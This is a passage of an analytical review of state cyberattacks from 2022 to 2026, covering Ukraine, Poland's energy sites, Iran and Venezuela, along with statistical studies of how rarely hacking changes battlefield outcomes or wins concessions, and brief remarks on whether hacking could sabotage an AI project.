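A smaller attack a month later came closer to causing physical harm. In January 2024, hackers interfered with the controllers of a heating company in Lviv, leaving more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which named the malware FrostyGoop, thought the attackers might have entered the network the previous April. Although the attack was precise and people felt its effects at once, the company's boilers and pipes survived, and its engineers only had to get the controllers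 working properly again.

Hackers attacked Ukraine's state railway in March 2025. Online ticket sales stopped for several days and queues formed at stations, but the trains kept running.

### Attacks on Russia and its allies

Ukraine and its supporters have hacked Russia in return. In the first days of the invasion, Ukraine's digital ministry recruited volunteers into an "IT Army" and gave them lists of targets such as banks, media outlets and government websites. The volunteers flooded sites with traffic, defaced them, and stole and published data, according to *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Kerr, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA. Figures that Bateman cites suggest that Ukraine's side leaked stolen files far more often than Russia's, with 63 such incidents against Russia and five against Ukraine by November 2022.

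Attacks on transport had a more direct military purpose. In early 2022, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, an activist group, disrupted the Belarusian railways, saying it wanted to slow the Russian troops entering Ukraine. Poor logistics helped defeat Russia's advance on Kyiv, but there were many reasons for that. Kerr says future studies should examine the hack, but does not claim that it decided the outcome.

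In July 2025, the same group and another called Silent Crow attacked Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline. The groups said they had spent a year in its network and destroyed thousands of servers. Aeroflot cancelled dozens of flights, and Russian prosecutors confirmed that hackers were to blame. The airline was flying most of its schedule again within a day or two, so either the groups exaggerated the damage or Aeroflot could operate without much of what they had destroyed.

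### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Poland is a NATO member and was not at war. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

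The hackers attacked the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. They entered through security devices that were open to the internet and required only a password. Many of the machines inside still had their default passwords. The hackers loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that let grid operators run the substations remotely, which made the controllers restart repeatedly and never work. On other machines, they deleted system files or changed the network address so that repair crews could not reach them.

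The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity. The hackers had enough access to interrupt production too. According to CERT Polska, losing the output of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

The attack on the heating plant took longer to prepare. Intruders were in its network by the spring of 2025, and in July they stole its entire database of user accounts. Investigators think it likely, but not certain, that the same people returned late in the year. On 29 December, the hackers sent a wiper to computers across the plant, but security software on those machines blocked it.

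In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the hackers had also reached a second heat and power plant. They got in through a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to contact remote equipment, a route CERT Polska's team had never seen before. They shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system (The Hacker News, 2026). The plant serves about 50,000 residents. Its staff began the recovery while the hackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

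Investigators disagreed at first about who was responsible for the attack. CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026). In July 2026, Britain and the European Union attributed the attack to Centre 16. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. This appears inconsistent with the Polish findings, in which a similar number refers to heating customers.

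Russia tried to destroy equipment at energy sites in a NATO country in midwinter. The official response, announced more than six months later, was economic. Koroleva (2026), in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*, reports that the EU froze the assets of nine people and four organisations linked to a decade of Russian hacking, and that Britain imposed sanctions on 24 targets. The response might have been harsher if the attack had left half a million people without heat.

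### Four operations that seem to defy the trilemma

Maschmeyer accepts that four wartime operations look like exceptions to his trade-off between speed, intensity and control: the attacks on Viasat, Ukrtelecom and Kyivstar, and the October 2022 attack on the power grid.

The Viasat attack is the easiest for him to explain. It did serious damage at exactly the right moment, but he estimates it took more than a year to prepare, while most other wipers released around then took a few weeks at most. It also spilled over into much of Europe, which he suspects strengthened Western support for Ukraine.

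The Ukrtelecom attack is harder for Maschmeyer to explain. The hackers took only a month, caused a very large outage and harmed nobody outside Ukraine. He argues that they did not have to find a flaw in the network because they had the login details of an employee in Russian-occupied territory. He doubts that the employee gave them up willingly. Earlier attempts to disrupt the company from a distance had achieved much less. His argument is even stronger if Ukrtelecom caused much of the outage itself by restricting service, as its account implies.

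He explains the Kyivstar attack in a similar way, relying on Vitiuk's statement about an insider. If the hackers had indeed been in the network for seven months, the attack was not especially fast either.

The 2022 attack on the grid is the most likely counterexample to the theory, because it took two months, which is quick for sabotage of that kind. Maschmeyer replies that Sandworm had been studying Ukrainian substations since 2015, and that its 2016 attack had already used commands for the same make of control software. He also suggests that an insider may have helped, because Mandiant could not work out how the hackers first got in, but he concedes that there is no hard evidence. His most convincing point is that nobody can show that the attack caused a blackout.

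The trade-offs still exist under these explanations, but Russia reduced them by using insiders, some of whom it gained through conquest, and through Sandworm's years of practice on the same equipment.

### Why the attacks achieved so little

Bateman reviews 25 explanations for Russia's modest results and concludes that no single one was decisive. He thinks Russia's hackers would not have done much better even if several of these factors had been reversed, including one or two of the most important.

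Ukraine was unusually hard to disrupt. Its internet had many providers and no single point whose loss would cripple the rest, and its engineers were used to improvising. Few victims of hacking have received as much foreign help. American specialists searched Ukrainian networks for intruders from December 2021 until days before the invasion. Microsoft, Amazon and other companies helped the government detect attacks and copy important data to servers abroad, and Starlink gave the army satellite internet that largely withstood Russian jamming and hacking.

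Bateman and Maschmeyer disagree about how much Ukraine had learned from being attacked. Maschmeyer sees a strong case that the defenders' experience is the main reason Ukraine did not suffer worse attacks. Bateman gives experience little weight. He argues that if it mattered so much, the favourite targets of other hacking powers would also have become steadily harder to attack, and he sees no sign of that. He gives more credit to money and training, noting that Ukraine suffered three exceptionally damaging attacks between 2015 and 2017 and none comparable from then until the invasion. But Ukraine was also gaining experience in those years, so either explanation fits this record.

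Other analysts put more blame on Russia. Kerr summarises the argument that its leaders expected a short war and kept their plans so secret that the hackers had no time to prepare for a long one. Bateman doubts this mattered much, because hackers who had lacked warning should have improved over the months, but their attacks were most numerous and inventive in the first weeks. He infers that Russia had used up its prepared attacks and could not replace them fast enough. It had too few hackers for a war against a country of 44 million people, and over a third of the Russian hacking with known targets that Microsoft tracked from February to June 2022 was aimed at countries other than Ukraine.

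Organisation made this worse. Russia has no unified cyber command, and its best hackers work for intelligence agencies with little practice in supporting troops.

Once the war had begun, Russia also had simpler ways to do damage than hacking. *Bits versus Bombs*, a commentary from the Estonian think tank ICDS (2022), observes that firing missiles at a country is easier than developing a sophisticated hacking tool. Hackers can reach distant places and conceal who sent them, but Russian missiles could already hit any part of Ukraine, and everyone assumed that Russia was behind the hacking anyway. In occupied areas, Russian forces could shut off the internet from inside the provider's building.

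Hackers may also leave a system running so that they can spy on it. In the first four months of the war, Ukraine's cybersecurity agency recorded 242 operations to gather information and 56 that put systems out of action. Russia seems to have gained little on the battlefield from this spying, since its artillery mostly found targets with drones and its commanders often ignored good intelligence. The wish to spy also cannot fully explain why hackers left systems running, since Russia was willing to bomb data centres and broadcasting towers.

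Kerr reports a related idea from the first year of the war, that Russia was saving its best cyber weapons for later. This has become much harder to believe after more than four years of war.

Wilde thinks Russia chose the wrong targets. It aimed most of its cyberattacks at public services and businesses, hoping to wear down the population's will to fight. Studies of bombing campaigns have repeatedly found that attacks on civilians produce more anger than surrender, and Wilde argues that Russia's hacking likewise hardened Ukrainian resolve and attracted foreign help. But military systems are better protected and harder to reach, so Russia may have attacked civilian systems partly because they were easier targets.

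### Which explanations carry over to other wars

Levite names three features of this war that may not recur: Russia's peculiar approach to cyber operations, the amount of outside help Ukraine received, and the experience of Ukraine's defenders. A more careful attacker might do better against a country with less outside help. Bateman gives the example of Taiwan, which has more technical skill than Ukraine but is an island whose communications may be easier to cut and whose allies may be slower to help. China probably has more military hackers than Russia, but it has very rarely attempted a destructive attack, so nobody knows how well its hackers would perform.

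Leading AI projects would start with some of the help that Ukraine received. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all helped to defend Ukrainian networks, and they also build and run many of the data centres that AI depends on.

The preference for missiles over hacking should carry over to any large war between well-armed states, but it matters much less when the rivals are at peace. For a government not yet willing to bomb its rival, hacking might be the most forceful option available, even though a missile is simpler and works better.

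Cyberattacks almost always need long preparation. Levite describes how this pushes states to strike early, because they may lose their access once fighting starts. Preparation can also alert the defender. Ukraine and its allies learned from Russia's earlier break-ins what was coming, including some of the intended targets.

The uncertain effect of cyberattacks is an equally general problem. Kerr cites the security scholar Herbert Lin, who argues that hacking is ill suited to targets that "absolutely, positively must be destroyed or disabled" with high confidence or on a fixed timetable. An AI project that a rival sees as a threat to its survival would be such a target.

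Yet hacking may be able to do more damage to a single project than the Ukrainian record suggests. Bateman finds that cyberattacks matter less in larger wars and work best in narrow operations or as part of a surprise opening attack. Sabotage of one AI developer would be narrow, and the attacker could choose when to strike. The attack on Poland's large heating plant had both advantages, and the attackers may have had nine months to prepare, but ordinary security software stopped it.

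## Cyberattacks in the conflicts over Iran and Venezuela

Ukraine had skilled defenders, rich allies and eight years of practice, so the modest results of Russia's cyberattacks there may not show what hackers could do to an easier target. The United States and Israel have some of the most capable hackers in the world. Since June 2025 both have attacked Iran, and the United States has also raided Venezuela, where the power grid had been failing for years. If a cyberattack can achieve what a missile can, these conflicts are among the most likely places to find an example.

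### Two banks and a currency exchange

In June 2025, Israel and Iran fought for 12 days, and American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On 17 June, hackers attacked Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that handles the pay of Iran's armed forces. An engineer at a banking software firm said in Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) that the attack had corrupted the data at both the bank's main data centre and the backup site staff tried to switch to. Staff rebuilt the system from partial copies stored offline, and basic card payments worked again by 20 June.

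The engineer said Bank Sepah recovered fully on 27 June, three days after the ceasefire. But on 29 June, Iran International reported that online banking and cash machines were still largely not working at Bank Sepah and Bank Pasargad. The engineer's firm had some reason to present the recovery as quick, because it makes the portable data centre that both banks used as a stopgap.

Predatory Sparrow, a group that analysts link to the Israeli state, claimed the attack on Bank Sepah. A day later, the group attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and destroyed more than $90 million, according to SecurityWeek. It moved the money to where nobody could retrieve it. Few cyberattacks cause a permanent loss like this. Engineers can restore a bank's records from a surviving copy, but they cannot undo a cryptocurrency payment that way.

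Neither attack replaced an air strike or is known to have helped one. The Atlantic Council's *What the Israel-Iran conflict revealed about wartime cyber operations* (2025) suggests that Predatory Sparrow wanted to show Tehran that Israel could cause chaos inside Iran. It calls the impact of the war's cyber activity "markedly limited" and says that most of the harm fell on ordinary citizens. The hackers probably disrupted fewer lives than Iran's own government did when it cut the country's internet traffic by 97 per cent on 20 June, supposedly to stop Israeli cyberattacks.

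Iran's hackers also contributed little to the fighting, though Israeli officials warned that they were breaking into home security cameras to see where Iranian missiles had landed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren’t* concludes that hacking had no meaningful effect on the battlefield in this war, in Gaza or in Ukraine. The American raid on Iran's nuclear sites may be an exception. Louise Marie Hurel's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions reports that American hackers disrupted Iran's air defences before the bombers arrived.

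### The first hours of the 2026 war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign, and one of the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) describes how hacking helped, based on *Financial Times* reporting. Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, one of which showed where bodyguards and drivers parked at Khamenei's compound. The cameras and hacked phone networks confirmed that he was about to meet senior officials there. A cyber operation then disrupted mobile phones near the compound so that his guards could not receive a warning.

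Hacking helped Israel choose when to strike Khamenei, but Israel still needed a bomb to kill him. The hacking relied on access that Israel had spent years building. According to RUSI, the CIA also passed on information from human sources about Khamenei's whereabouts, so the strike might have succeeded without the hacked cameras.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a much broader effect, saying that cyber and space operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", The Record reported. He did not separate the effects of hacking from those of bombing, which may have cut some of Iran's fibre-optic cables.

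About four hours into the attack, Iran's government shut down the internet nationwide. Uren doubts that it did so only because of hacking, since it does the same during protests. But he suggests that the better a cyber campaign works, the more likely the victim is to take such drastic steps. The cameras also lost much of their value once the bombs began to fall, because officials abandoned their routines and went to bunkers. Caine said that cyber support continued through the first 57 hours, so Uren's four hours are best read as the period when hacking gave the attackers a large advantage.

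Kuhu Badgi and Lauryn Williams think this kind of account understates the importance of hacking. In *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, they say that cyberspace is "no longer solely an enabler in conflict". Their main example is BadeSaba, a prayer-time app with more than 5 million downloads. As the bombing started, hackers used it to promise amnesty to Iranians who changed sides. Other hackers put anti-government messages on official news sites. Badgi and Williams do not report that any soldiers deserted as a result, and the messages were timed to accompany an air campaign.

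### Iran's response

Iran's hackers were surprisingly quiet in the first days of the US-Israeli strikes. CU Times' *Iranian hacking groups go dark during US Israeli military strikes* (2026) gives the internet shutdown as one major reason. It also quotes an Iranian expatriate researcher who says the country's hackers had long exaggerated their abilities. In CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, Nikita Shah adds that air strikes may have destroyed equipment the hackers needed, and that Israel said it had bombed their headquarters.

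An analysis from West Point's Modern War Institute puts more weight on preparation. The United States and Israel had spent years gaining access to systems inside Iran, so they could act at once. Iran had done less of this, so its hackers had to look for ways in after the war had put defenders on alert. That would explain why Iranian attacks started weakly and became more visible later.

By mid-March, hackers tied to Iran's intelligence ministry had wiped data from Stryker, an American medical technology company. Shah writes that the attack wiped tens of thousands of devices and delayed medical supplies, but thinks such attacks cause short-term disruption and would not alter the war. The Soufan Center's *Cyber Operations as Iran's Asymmetric Leverage* (2026) takes the attack more seriously, as a sign that Iran could still do damage far from the battlefield. Both views can be right, since an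 attack can be expensive for a company without giving the attacker a military advantage.

Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, reported a rise in attempted cyberattacks from about 1,600 incidents in June 2025 to 4,800 in the 2026 conflict (The News International, *Israel accuses Iran of ‘intensifying’ cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive*, 2026). These counts do not measure harm, and the second appears to cover a longer period. Karadi described some of the attacking groups as very skilled but said "we can handle them" (The Express Tribune, *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says*, 2026).

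Around the middle of the year, SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* still described the danger as "quieter than the public narrative". The firm worried most about the access that Iranian hackers were keeping for possible later use. By November, the *Wall Street Journal* was describing a new level of Iranian aggression, as quoted in Political Wire's *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026).

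### A British power plant and American waterworks

In July 2026, hackers forced a small British power plant to shut down. *The Telegraph* first reported the attack and linked the hackers to Iran, according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources made that link and said the shutdown lasted four days. Michael Shanks, a British energy minister, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name the site (Zorz, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026).

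The attack had a real physical effect because it stopped a power plant, which *The Telegraph* believed no earlier hack had done in Britain. But officials said the wider grid was never in danger. One government source called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it was far too small to be legally required to report cyberattacks. None of the published accounts mentions broken equipment, so the attack looks disruptive rather than destructive.

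The hackers' purpose is unclear, but *The Telegraph* suggests that they may have wanted to demonstrate what they could do. If so, attacking a minor target partly avoided the problem that Neuman and Poznansky describe, because it showed the hackers' skill without revealing which larger targets they could reach. British officials would still have had to guess whether the same hackers could stop a large, well-protected station.

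Around the same time, hackers attacked dozens of water facilities in 12 American states. Some places flooded or lost water pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. US government sources believed the attacks came from Iran. The facilities were thousands of miles from the fighting, and neither these attacks nor the one in Britain supported any known military operation.

### The reported blackout in Israel

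In late November 2026, a *Times of India* report blamed a cyberattack for a blackout in several Israeli cities and raised the possibility in its headline that Iran was responsible. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026) repeated the claim but noted that the *Times of India* report gave no confirmed attribution or method.

Parts of Israel did lose power for about 20 minutes on the evening of 26 November. The Israel Electric Corporation blamed a short circuit, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026). A utility might prefer not to admit that it had been hacked, but nobody has produced evidence that hackers caused the outage.

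### The loss of power in Caracas

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. Many news reports attributed the outage to hackers. If those reports were right, this is the best public example of a cyberattack that took effect exactly when soldiers needed it.

American officials have said less on the record than those reports imply. President Donald Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", and later credited a device he called a "discombobulator". Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had contributed to the "layering" of effects. Five months later, the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), by the head of Cyber Command, praised the command's staff for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission. In these remarks,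 neither general attributed the blackout to hacking.

Unnamed officials were more definite, telling the *New York Times* that hackers had cut the power and disrupted air defence radars, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*. They said the hackers restored electricity within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying had none for up to three days. Former officials and security experts quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) also found a cyberattack plausible.

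The physical damage is much better documented. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm in war, published the exact locations of two damaged substations. The state electricity company said the attack had severely damaged both and put four power lines out of service. On 4 January, it listed dozens of areas still without power. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes damage at a third substation, inside the Fuerte Tiuna military base. It also describes footage from the sites that shows apparent bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil.

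Grid and military experts who examined this material told CyberScoop that the damage alone was enough to explain the outages. One questioned why anyone who planned to shoot at the substations would also need hackers. The outages may also have been smaller than Trump implied. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer whose colleagues were in the country, said that only a few areas lost power and that it returned within minutes to a couple of hours.

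These different durations suggest that hackers may have caused the shortest outages, while gunfire and explosives caused those that lasted hours or days. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, thought a cyberattack might have come first so that more of the missiles would get through. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, suggested that troops could then have damaged equipment to stop the Venezuelans from quickly restoring power. Both were speculating, and no public forensic evidence shows that hackers switched anything off.

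In RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, Hurel adds jamming and graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment, to the list of likely methods. She also stresses how fragile the grid was. When most of Venezuela lost power in 2019, Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts traced the failure to a fire that had destroyed transmission lines. Hurel argues that a neglected grid is easier to break into but harder to disrupt in a controlled way, because other parts may fail unexpectedly.

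If hackers did darken part of Caracas for a few minutes, they still faced Maschmeyer's trade-offs. Montgomery estimated that the planners needed months to find cyber targets but only days to prepare the physical strikes, and he called the grid "an easy cyber target". The hackers would have achieved good timing and control, but the attack would have taken long preparation and had only a brief effect. That was enough for a one-night raid. Hurel doubts that the blackout was essential, because the mission depended on disabling Venezuela's air defences, which jamming or bombs could do even with the power on.

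Trump's boast about the blackout may matter more for future threats than the blackout did for the raid. Badgi and Williams call his decision to claim credit unprecedented. He showed other governments that the United States was willing to use such attacks, without revealing how they worked. But rivals cannot tell how much of the blackout was due to hacking, so they have learned little about American capability.

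### Whether hacking works only against weaker opponents

Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyber operations have affected the battlefield only when the attacker was far stronger, which they call "overmatch". Their examples are Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, the American campaign against Islamic State's online operations in 2016, and Caracas. They contrast these with Ukraine, where the two sides were closer to equal and Russia's cyberattacks achieved little. They also say hacking was not decisive in any of these conflicts and only supported other forces.

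| Operation | Was the attacker's side stronger? | Effect and how long it lasted | Relation to physical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Sepah, June 2025 | Yes | Card payments down for three days, other services for ten or more | Accompanied air strikes, with no known benefit to them |
| Nobitex, June 2025 | Yes | Permanent loss of more than $90 million | Accompanied air strikes, with no known benefit to them |
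| Phones near Khamenei's compound, February 2026 | Yes | Guards unable to receive warnings, for an unknown time | Supported an air strike |
| Stryker, March 2026 | No | Loss of data and short-term delays to medical supplies | Retaliation away from the battlefield |
| British power plant, July 2026 | No, if Iran was responsible | No generation for four days | No known link to a military operation |
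| Caracas, January 2026 | Yes | Possibly a few minutes without power | Supported a raid |

The 2026 war fits the claim well. The stronger side used hacking to help kill an enemy leader, while Iran's cyberattacks had no visible effect on the fighting. But the Caracas outage is weaker evidence than Bahrami and colleagues suggest, because they attribute it to hackers and do not mention the damaged substations.

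It is also hard to tell in advance which wars count as overmatch. Russia had a much larger army than Ukraine in February 2022, and many people expected it to win quickly. If Kyiv had fallen within days, the Viasat hack might now be a standard example of a strong attacker using cyberattacks well. Analysts who judge the balance of strength by a war's outcome will nearly always find the claim true.

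Preparation could explain much of the same pattern. The United States and Israel were stronger than Iran, but they had also spent years inside its networks and chose the day the war began. Strong states are more likely to have these advantages, so a handful of wars cannot show whether strength or preparation matters more. If preparation matters more, a state no stronger than its target could do well in a surprise attack after studying that target for years.

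Away from the battlefield, a large gap in power between countries seems to matter less. Iran was much weaker than the United States, yet its hackers wiped an American company's data. They needed a poorly protected victim, and even powerful countries have many. This fits Slayton's view that results depend on the particular attacker and defender.

The claim that hacking only supports other forces holds in every battlefield case here. But the United States and Israel had already decided to use force, so they had no reason to find out what hackers could achieve alone. A closer test came in 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. Trump called off an air strike, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian intelligence instead. Hurel notes that observers saw this as a measured response that limited escalation. The cyberattack replaced the air strike as a milder reprisal, not as another way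 to do the same damage.

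## Statistical studies of cyber operations

The best-known cyberattacks are famous because something unusual happened, so they may be a poor guide to what hacking normally achieves. Some researchers have instead looked for patterns across hundreds or thousands of operations.

Several statistical studies use the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), which records cyber operations between pairs of rival states. Version 2.0 covers 2000 to 2020. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the dataset with curated lists of attacks, because the dataset's researchers classify every incident by the same fixed rules. A European project, EuRepoC, publishes its own data. One version lists an incident once for each country it affected, so counting the rows would overstate the number of attacks.

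### Whether hacking changed the fighting in Ukraine and Syria

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) tested whether violence by one side in the war that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014 fell in the days after a burst of cyberattacks by the other, as it should if hacking can force an enemy to hold back. They collected 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 violent events up to February 2016, keeping only those that more than one source had reported. The cyberattacks came from news reports, hackers' own claims and a security firm's records of unusually heavy internet traffic. They also conducted 14 interviews with hackers and security experts.

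From these data they made four daily counts: physical attacks by the government's side, physical attacks by the rebels, and cyberattacks by the supporters of each. They then used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each count from the recent values of all four:

Yₜ = B₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + BₚYₜ₋ₚ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + eₜ

Here Yₜ holds the four counts for day t, and the B terms measure how strongly the counts on each of the previous p days predict them. Xₜ marks elections, ceasefires and holidays, which could affect both hacking and fighting, and G measures their effect. The two μ terms allow for a steady trend, and eₜ is the part of the counts the model does not predict. The main analysis covers the period of heaviest fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015.

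Kostyuk and Zhukov tested whether past counts of one kind of attack improved forecasts of another (Granger causality). Physical attacks by each side clearly helped to predict physical attacks by the other, with p values that round to zero. (A p value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none exists.) Hacking by either side did not help to predict the other side's violence, with p values of 0.76 for pro-rebel hacking and government violence and 0.23 for pro-Ukrainian hacking and rebel violence.

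The model also estimates how much of the variation in one count comes from unexpected changes in another. Over 30 days, rebel attacks accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in government attacks, and government attacks for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel attacks. Pro-rebel hacking accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in government attacks, and pro-Ukrainian hacking for almost none of the variation in rebel attacks. The two sides' hackers also did not seem to respond to each other.

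Kostyuk and Zhukov found much the same in Syria, where they studied 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016. They are more cautious about this result because the war had many factions and their model included only the government's side and the main opposition.

The study's main weakness is the kind of hacking it covers. One volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 1,392 of the 1,841 attacks in Ukraine. The most common method was flooding websites with traffic, followed by gathering intelligence from sources such as hacked security cameras. The group's leader vowed to continue until the rebels laid down their arms, but it is hard to see why blocked websites would have made them do so. He also said that he had offered Ukraine's security service help and intelligence from the cameras, but that it had refused to cooperate.

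Daily national totals can also hide important effects. If hackers disabled one unit's radios for an afternoon, the total for the whole front might barely change. The December 2015 power cut falls outside the main period, and even in the longer series it is one event among hundreds. A few of the many alternative tests did find links between hacking and fighting, but running so many tests will usually produce some by chance.

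The study is good evidence that a steady stream of minor cyberattacks did not affect the pace of two wars, but it cannot show what a severe attack on a carefully chosen target would do. Kostyuk and Zhukov compare hacking to air power in the First World War, when armies mostly used aircraft to observe the enemy and had not yet learned to bomb well.

### Whether states hack instead of fighting

Even if hacking has little effect on a battlefield, a state might use it to avoid going to war. *Fighting in Cyberspace* (Kostyuk and Gartzke 2024) examines whether states hack as a substitute for military force, as a complement to it, or independently of it. The paper combines DCID with a long-established dataset of military disputes between states, and separates hacking during a dispute from hacking before or after one.

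Kostyuk and Gartzke's *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) summarises evidence that, with a few notable exceptions, rival states from 2000 to 2010 used hacking neither as a substitute for military campaigns nor as a complement to them. Kostyuk and Gartzke say this is because hacking is hard to time to match events on the ground and serves different purposes from military force. A state can steal a rival's secrets through a network, but it needs troops to take the rival's land.

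They did find an indirect connection, which they call "indirect substitution". As a country's internet access grows, it becomes more likely to take part in cyber conflict, as attacker or victim, and less likely to take part in conventional conflict. They attribute this to the rising value of information compared with territory. But internet access tends to grow along with wealth and trade, which may also make countries less willing to fight, so its effect is difficult to isolate.

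The data in that summary end in 2010, before any of the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. They also describe what states usually did, which may differ from what states could have done. Kostyuk and Gartzke name Stuxnet as an exception in which governments used hacking as a substitute for air strikes. MAIM depends on states being able to repeat that exception, and an average over many disputes is weak evidence of whether they can.

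### Russian operations before and after the invasion

The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 let researchers compare one state's hacking in peace and war. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compared 28 Russian operations against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020 with 47 from 29 November 2021 to 9 May 2022. The earlier operations came from DCID, and CSIS's researchers found the later ones in reports by the Ukrainian government and by Microsoft.

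DCID rates the severity of each operation from 0 to 10. Level 0 means no cyber activity, and level 1 is a passive operation. Level 4 is a widespread intrusion into several government, economic, military or critical private networks. At level 5, hackers get into one or more critical networks and attempt physical destruction. Level 10 is an operation that kills large numbers of people. None of Russia's operations against Ukraine before the invasion scored higher than 5.

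*The Missing Cyber Storm* (Valeriano, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers had expected hacking to become more frequent and more severe. Instead, average severity fell from 3.18 before the invasion to 2.45 after it, according to *Digital Storm?*, a National Interest article by two of the study's co-authors. The fall was statistically significant.

| | 2000 to 2020 | November 2021 to May 2022 |
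|---|---|---|
| Russian operations against Ukraine | 28 | 47 |
| Average severity (0 to 10) | 3.18 | 2.45 |
| Share aimed at private targets | 57% | 60% |
| Share aimed at civilian government | 32% | 32% |
| Share aimed at military targets | 11% | 9% |
| Concessions by Ukraine | 0 | 0 |

These results are easy to misread. In places, CSIS says only that severity did not increase, which could suggest that it stayed the same. The study's 75 per cent increase is in the number of operations, not their severity, and even that figure is misleading because it compares a count covering two decades with one covering about five months. The National Interest wrongly says that 57 per cent of Russia's earlier attacks "originated from" private groups, when that is the share that targeted them.

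Average severity falls when small attacks multiply faster than large ones, so a lower average does not mean that Russia did less damage. During the later period, 57 per cent of the operations were disruptive and 21 per cent were espionage. That leaves up to ten attempts to degrade or destroy systems in about five months, compared with about eight in the previous two decades. These attempts became much more frequent even as their share of Russia's operations fell.

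The change of sources could also explain some of the fall. Weekly wartime reports are likely to include minor incidents that researchers compiling a 20-year history would miss, which would lower the average even if Russia's methods had stayed the same. The count stops in May 2022, so it leaves out the October attack on the power grid and the attack on Kyivstar.

The data are more informative about coordination with conventional forces. Valeriano and colleagues found that only 7 of the 47 cyber operations were combined with conventional ones. Russia's hackers also kept attacking much the same kinds of target as before, although the army now had an obvious use for attacks on military systems.

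### How often hacking wins concessions

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, who worked on both DCID and the CSIS study, also record whether an operation won a concession, meaning that the victim changed its behaviour in the attacker's favour. Russia began 113 recorded operations and campaigns against its rivals between 2000 and 2020, and one produced a tangible political concession. CSIS prints this rate as 0.088 per cent, but one in 113 is 0.88 per cent. Because the estimate is based on a single success, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends to almost 5 per cent.

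The low success rate supports the view that hacking is a weak tool of coercion, but it does not measure how often cyber threats work, because many of the 113 operations were probably never meant to win a concession. A spy who copies a ministry's email, for example, makes no demands and tries to go unnoticed. Excluding such operations would raise the success rate, but it might still be low because there were so few successes.

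Successful deterrence is also missing from the data. If a government cancels a project because it fears being hacked, its rival has no reason to attack, and researchers have no incident to record. The rate is therefore better evidence about compellence than about deterrence.

### What insurers paid for a hack and for missile strikes

Johansmeyer's *Cyber Warfare Hasn't Made Sense in Ukraine and Likely Won't Anywhere Else* uses insurance losses to compare hacking with missiles. In May 2021, a criminal gang called DarkSide hacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast. The pipeline was out of service for five days, and the insured loss was about $10 million. In March 2022, a missile hit the Syvash wind farm in southern Ukraine, which was still out of action nine months later. Johansmeyer gives no separate insured loss for Syvash, but strikes on four Ukrainian wind farms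 caused an average loss of about €200 million, roughly 20 times the loss from the pipeline hack.

The figures come from PCS, an insurance data firm that Johansmeyer headed at the time. Its data cover about 70 per cent of the insurance market on average, and insured losses can be much smaller than total losses. In the pipeline case, insured losses would not include the cost to every driver and business that ran short of fuel.

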